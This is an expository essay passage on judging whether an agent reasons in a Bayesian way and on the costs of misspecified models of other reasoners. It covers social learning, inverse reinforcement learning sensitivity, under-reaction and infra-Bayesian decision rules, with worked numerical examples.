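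### Data that would settle a particular case

The most useful extra information is the agent's probabilities for her own future beliefs, which Bohren and Hauser call a belief forecast. A forecast and an updating rule fit the same Bayesian model if and only if the forecast averages to her present belief and the posteriors she expects to be possible are the ones her rule can produce. When both conditions hold, there is essentially only one such model.

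A Bayesian model fits the patient who ignores the base rate only if she forecasts a 12% chance of reaching 75%, because her only possible posteriors are 75% and 12.5%, and her forecast must average to her present 20%. If she knows that 42% of tests are positive and foresees her own reactions, her expected posterior is 39%, so no Bayesian model fits. If she instead expects to react correctly, her forecast averages to 20%, but no Bayesian model fits because a positive test takes her to 75%, which she had not thought possible.

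An observer can also ask the doctor, before the test, for her probabilities of all four combinations of illness and result. Suppose she gives 0.9% for ill and positive, 0.1% for ill and negative, 9.9% for healthy and positive, and 89.1% for healthy and negative. If the result is positive, her probability of illness should become 0.9/10.8, or 8.3%. If she says 90% instead, she has contradicted her own figures, whether or not they were accurate.

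She could still claim that she had noticed something else about the patient. The observer therefore has to control what she sees, for example by giving her written cases in which only the test result is new. He should vary the base rates and tests across several cases, since a single wrong answer could be a slip. He should also reward accurate answers so that she has a reason to report what she thinks. A consistent pattern of contradictions would show that she doesn't follow Bayes' rule on problems of this kind. But she might follow it on a ward, with patients she has known for years and base rates she has learned from experience.

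Some departures from Bayesianism can be detected without any new evidence. The football fan's credences summed to more than 1 before the match began, so no model of the signals can make them Bayesian. The woman who preferred the coin to either bet on the wrestler is a harder case, because she might just dislike gambling on wrestling.

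## What a wrong model of another reasoner costs

If a doctor contradicts her own figures in case after case, an observer can tell that Bayes' rule is a poor model of her, but not which model would be a good one. The observer will probably try something simple, such as base-rate neglect plus random error, which won't fit her exactly either. A model is misspecified if its hypotheses do not include the true one, and nearly every model of a real person is misspecified. So it matters a great deal whether an approximately right model leads to approximately right beliefs.

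### Where belief ends up

The statistician Robert Berk answered this in 1966 for a simple case, in which each observation is independent of the others and comes from the same process. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, use his result as a benchmark. If none of the observer's hypotheses is true, his belief concentrates on the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For true probabilities $p$ and a hypothesis $q$, the divergence is

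$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with $q$ when the truth is $p$.

Suppose an agent picks heads 60% of the time, and an observer considers only two hypotheses, that she picks it 50% of the time or 80% of the time, which he initially thinks equally likely. The 50% hypothesis is closer to her actual behaviour, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.020 nats, compared with 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis. After 100 choices, 60 of them heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%, so the observer is 99.98% sure of a false hypothesis.

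In this case the error may do him little harm. If someone offers him a ticket that pays $1 on heads, he makes the right decision at 45 cents and at 65 cents. He goes wrong only if the price is between 50 and 60 cents, and at 55 cents he gives up an expected 5 cents by refusing. His forecasts also remain nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis on his list, because the log-loss bound holds for every hypothesis with positive weight, true or not. But his log loss is on average 0.020 nats per choice higher than that of someone who knows the truth, so the total gap between them grows without limit.

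A short list of hypotheses can also make similar agents look very different. If a Bayesian agent considers only the hypotheses that another agent picks heads 50% or 80% of the time, it will eventually favor 50% when the true rate is below about 66% and 80% when the true rate is above that. It will therefore become almost certain that an agent who picks heads 65% of the time has a rate of 50%, and that one who picks heads 67% of the time has a rate of 80%.

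The closest hypothesis in Berk's sense also doesn't always have the closest probabilities. Suppose an agent picks heads 99% of the time, and the observer considers only "always heads" and "60% heads". The first time the agent picks tails, the observer has to rule out "always heads" and settle on "60% heads". This is a good reason to include some random error in any model of a person, even a person who seldom makes mistakes.

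If the observer allows for a continuous range of possibilities, a small misunderstanding of his evidence usually does little harm. Frick and colleagues prove this for a lone observer who receives a stream of signals and is slightly wrong about how often each signal occurs in each state. His final belief is still close to the truth.

### When people learn from one another

This result fails when the signals are other people's choices and those people are learning in the same way. In Frick and colleagues' model, each member of a large population gets one private signal about the world at the start and then, in every later period, sees what one randomly chosen stranger does. People's actions depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs. Everyone eventually learns the truth if they all know how tastes vary in the population, but if they are all wrong about this, even very slightly, they may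 all become certain of the same falsehood.

A simplified version, in which everyone sees what the whole population does in each round, shows how this happens. Suppose a new cereal has a quality between 0 and 10, and 80% of people buy it if they think its quality is above their standard. Those standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Another 10% always buy the cereal because the maker pays them to, and the remaining 10% never buy it. If everyone thinks the quality is $x$, the percentage who buy is $10+8x$. But everyone believes that the maker pays only 9% and that 11% never buy, so they expect $9+8x$.

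Suppose the quality is 3 and people's first impressions lead them to the right answer. They expect 33% to buy, but 34% do. They conclude that the quality must be 3.125. Now 35% buy when they expected 34%, so they revise their estimate to 3.25. After 56 such revisions they reach 10, the highest quality possible, and they would have reached it whatever the quality really was.

Frick and colleagues say that learning has become "decoupled" from the truth. The quality of the cereal affected people's first impressions, but these count for less and less as each person sees more purchases. Later purchases depend on quality only through the buyers' beliefs, which came from watching other buyers. The only stable beliefs are then those at which expected purchases match actual ones, or those at the end of the range, and the true quality doesn't affect which beliefs these are.

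The mistake may also be impossible to notice. Suppose people underestimate how much tastes vary, believing only 5% always buy and 5% never do. They expect $5+9x$ percent to buy, which equals the true figure only when $x$ is 5. They end up certain that the quality is 5, whatever it really is. From then on, exactly half the population buys the cereal, as they expect.

Frick and colleagues prove that for any true distribution of tastes, and any state of the world, some arbitrarily small misjudgement would make almost everyone certain of that state. Other misjudgements do less damage and leave a few possible final beliefs, with higher ones for higher true states. Several conditions would prevent the breakdown:

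- People keep getting informative private signals. If the signals are weak, however, the result is nearly as bad.
- There are only a few possible states. If the cereal's quality could only be 3 or 9, 34% buying would still fit 3 much better than 9. The more states there are, the smaller the mistake that causes trouble.
- Some people know how tastes really vary, and know exactly how many others don't. If they are even slightly wrong about that number, they can end up as badly mistaken as everyone else.

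The theorem also concerns the long run, and a smaller misjudgement takes longer to do damage. The result is less worrying for a product like cereal, because people soon find out whether they like it. It is more worrying when the consequences appear late, as with the health effects of a drug or a politician's performance in office.

People can also pick up a wrong model from one another. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) describes a model in which people share both their beliefs and their ideas of what each hypothesis predicts, but never check those ideas against the data. Suppose 80% of a town is vaccinated but only 60% of its severely ill patients are, so the vaccine works. Ann expects 50% of severely ill patients to be vaccinated if the vaccine works, and Bob expects 20%. Both expect 80% if it doesn't. Ann will conclude that it works, and Bob that it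 doesn't.

If Ann and Bob share only their conclusions, and Ann's have nine times the influence of Bob's, both come to believe that the vaccine works. If they also pool their ideas of what a working vaccine looks like, and Bob's ideas have as much influence as Ann's, their shared expectation becomes 33%. That fits the data worse than 80% does, so both reject the vaccine. With other patterns of influence, sharing can correct people who misread the evidence. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides show that the result depends on whose reading dominates.

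### Inferring goals with a wrong model of planning

An observer can predict someone perfectly and still be wrong about her. For example, if he mistakes the woman who relies only on her barometer for a Bayesian, his model has zero divergence from her choices, but he is wrong about her prior.

Steinhardt and Evans argued in a 2017 blog post that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but gives less assurance that the hidden quantities in a model are right. They also worry about observers who see only a short stretch of each person's life. Someone who watched a student revise every evening for a week might conclude that she enjoys it, when she dislikes it and is preparing for an exam in June.

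Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have worked out which mistakes about planning matter when an observer infers rewards from behaviour. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an observer who assumes perfectly optimal choice cannot rely on the goals he infers unless that assumption is exactly right, while one who assumes softmax choice can be wrong in many ways and still infer the right goals. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the softmax observer can misjudge the agent's sensitivity to differences in value by any amount. If he assumes half the true figure, he will infer rewards twice their true size but still rank them correctly.

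The same mistake does more harm to an observer who knows the agent's goals and is trying to infer her beliefs, because his estimate of her beliefs depends on the sensitivity he assumes. So whether an error is harmless depends on what the observer is trying to find out.

Errors about how much the agent discounts the future can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that however small the error in the discount factor, the error in the inferred reward can be large. Suppose two women can each walk north to a café or walk south, which is worth nothing to either of them. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89.

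| | Reward for the walk north | Reward for the coffee | Value of going north at 0.9 | Value at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Second woman | −900 | 1,010 | 9 | −1.1 |

Both women behave identically, so the observer has to infer the same rewards for both. But by his own discount factor, a person with the first woman's rewards should go north, and a person with the second woman's should go south. Whatever rewards he infers, he will be badly wrong about at least one of the women. With larger losses and gains that nearly cancel, an error of 0.001 would be enough to cause this.

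Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead. Suppose one person gets 5 from a gamble whether she wins or loses, and another gets 1,005 for winning and −995 for losing. At a 50% chance of winning, the gamble is worth 5 to both, but at 49% it is worth −15 to the second. This matters for observers of non-Bayesian agents because an agent plans with the odds as she sees them. If she is slightly wrong about the odds and an observer assumes she knows the true ones, the observer makes this kind of error.

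These worst cases show that a nearly right model of planning doesn't guarantee small errors, but they don't show how often the errors are large. Nobody feels strongly enough about coffee to produce such a case, but people do train as doctors and save for pensions, where a large sacrifice now brings a somewhat larger benefit later. Skalse and Abate also prove that slight errors in the record of someone's behaviour can lead to large errors about that person's rewards, though they note that their proof relies on agents who care very little about anything. They cite a study by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors and better models reduced them, which is some reason to keep improving the models.

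### Checking the model and enlarging it

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so the observer of the 60% agent can't learn from it that both of his hypotheses are poor. He can find out by checking the better one, that she picks heads half the time, against her choices. If it were true, he would expect about 500 heads in 1,000 choices, give or take 16. She has picked heads 600 times, so the hypothesis fits poorly, and he can widen his prior to cover every frequency from 0 to 1.

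The wider prior guarantees that his forecasts will approach her true frequency, but he learns more slowly than he would with a short list that included it. The table shows how much his total log loss, in nats, exceeds that of someone who knew her true frequency, assuming the share of heads in the record matches it.

| True frequency of heads | Observer's prior | After 100 choices | After 1,000 choices |
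|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Only 50% or 80% | 2.7 | 20.8 |
| 60% | Every frequency | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 50% | Only 50% or 80% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | Every frequency | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Someone who will see only a hundred choices loses little by using the wrong list. Over a thousand, the wider prior is much safer.

Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, raises two further objections to enlarging the prior. It may be unclear how to fill the gaps between models of different kinds, such as a regression and a forecasting algorithm built from decision trees. A Bayesian also has no reason to enlarge the prior, since he is certain that one of his hypotheses is true.

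An orthodox Bayesian would answer that the observer was never certain that one of his two hypotheses was true. He wrote down only two for convenience, and he should have kept some probability for "something else". This seems right about what he believed. But he can't make a forecast from "something else" until he says what it is, and if he makes up a hypothesis to fit the choices already on record, he needs new choices to test it fairly.

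### Under-reacting on purpose

Massari's own remedy is to keep the short list and revise beliefs too little. If $\mu_t$ is the observer's current belief and $B(\mu_t)$ is what Bayes' rule would make of it after the next observation, he moves to

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_t+\alpha\,B(\mu_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, he moves a fifth of the way.

In the heads example, a Bayesian's belief in the 80% hypothesis falls to almost nothing, and his forecast settles at 50%. The under-reacting observer never becomes sure of either hypothesis. When his weight on the 80% hypothesis is one third, his forecast is 60%, and on average her next choice leaves that weight unchanged. If the weight drifts above or below one third, her choices tend to bring it back. So his forecasts fluctuate around the true probability, even though neither of his hypotheses is correct. In this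 example, this happens for any $\alpha$ below about 0.65.

Massari studies traders in a market, where the better forecaster gradually takes the other's wealth. He proves that a trader who under-reacts to evidence never loses everything to a Bayesian with the same hypotheses and information, whatever happens. But the Bayesian loses everything if some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than any one of them and the other trader under-reacts strongly enough.

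In exchange for this protection, the under-reacting observer takes longer to find out which of his hypotheses is right, if one is. Massari's bound on his total extra log loss, compared with a Bayesian's, is $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{m}$, where $m$ is the smallest prior weight on the list. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, this is 3.5 nats for two equally likely hypotheses and 69 nats if the smallest prior weight is one in a million. He also gains nothing in the long run if the truth lies outside the range of his list. For example, if the agent picks heads 90% of the time and the list contains only 50% and 80%, no mixture of the two predicts better than 80% alone.

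An orthodox Bayesian can reply that the under-reacting trader is a Bayesian with a different prior. Massari partly agrees, and shows that the trader's forecasts match those of a Bayesian whose hypotheses depend on everything that has happened so far. But he says a person would find it nearly impossible to work out those hypotheses without the under-reaction rule, which is an easier way to get the same forecasts.

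### Sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel would change what counts as a hypothesis. In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it may leave parts of the world entirely open. For example, "every second digit is zero" is a hypothesis about a sequence of digits that makes no forecast about the others. The agent has prior weights $w_k$ over such sets $C_k$, and chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

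$$\sum_k w_k \min_{P\in C_k} E_P[U(\pi)]$$

The agent assumes the worst within each set and then averages over the sets. Kosoy told AXRP that if the real world lies in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it.

According to Kosoy, Bayesian reasoning has no guarantees when the truth lies outside the prior, except under strong assumptions about the world's long-run behavior. This is too pessimistic about forecasts, which can't be much worse than those of the best hypothesis in the prior, but it is fair about decisions. For example, the matching pennies player who was certain that his opponent ignored earlier rounds lost every round to someone who was alternating.

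The worst-case rule makes the observer too cautious. Suppose he knows only that the agent picks heads between 55% and 65% of the time. He won't pay 58 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, or 42 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. If she actually picks heads 60% of the time, he has passed up an expected gain of 2 cents on the first ticket. He is behaving like the woman who preferred the coin to either bet on the wrestler.

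He also has trouble sticking to a plan when he learns something. Suppose he knows that a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock a third of the time, but not how she divides the rest between paper and scissors. He wins $1 if she plays scissors. If she doesn't, he has to say "rock" or "paper", without tossing a coin, and wins $1 if he is right. Beforehand, planning to say "paper" gives him a two-thirds chance of winning however she divides the rest, while planning to say "rock" might give him only one third. Then he hears that she didn't play scissors. She may never play paper, so his worst-case chance of winning is now zero if he says "paper" and one third if he says "rock". If he simply updates every distribution in his set, he switches to "rock".

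Kosoy and Appel avoid this by adding terms for how likely the present situation was beforehand and how well the plan would have done in the other situations, which makes the theory considerably more complicated. When Kosoy described it in 2021, she and her colleagues had proved specific rates of learning only for toy settings. She expected good results for games between several such agents but had not yet developed them.

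A Bayesian would naturally reply by putting a prior over everything in the set and averaging. Kosoy answers that the average gives a definite forecast for every digit, including digits the observer cannot predict. This objection is strong if the unpredictable part of the world is another agent who gains from the observer's mistakes. But a doctor or a commuter has no wish to defeat the observer, so the worst case is seldom relevant and the average will usually serve the observer better.

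### Measuring whether a model is good enough

No single score shows that a model of a person is good enough, because the same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

An observer who wants forecasts can compare his log loss on new choices with that of a more flexible forecaster, such as one who starts with the wider prior. If his loss is 0.020 nats higher per choice, he can work out which of his decisions would change if he closed the gap, and whether they matter enough to justify the effort. Someone buying tickets on heads would decide differently only at prices between 50 and 60 cents.

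If a Bayesian uses another agent's statements as evidence, he can check his model of her on questions whose answers are now known. When he ended up 80% confident after hearing from her, he should have been right about 80% of the time. He should check her surprising statements separately, because a model that works for her everyday remarks may be wrong about those.

To test his conclusions about what she wants or believes, he needs a setting where rival explanations predict different choices, like the week with the sprinkler, and he should write down his prediction beforehand. Forecasts in a familiar setting can't validate those conclusions. Skalse and Abate advise evaluating inferred rewards carefully before relying on them. An easy precaution is to repeat the inference with slightly different discount factors and odds. If 0.89 and 0.91 lead to opposite conclusions about her goals, he doesn't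 yet know what they are.

When people learn from each other, even a perfect match between their expected and actual behaviour proves little, as the cereal buyers show. A better test is to take products whose quality a laboratory has measured independently and check whether people think more highly of the good ones. If people are just as confident in the bad ones, an observer can learn nothing about quality from their agreement.
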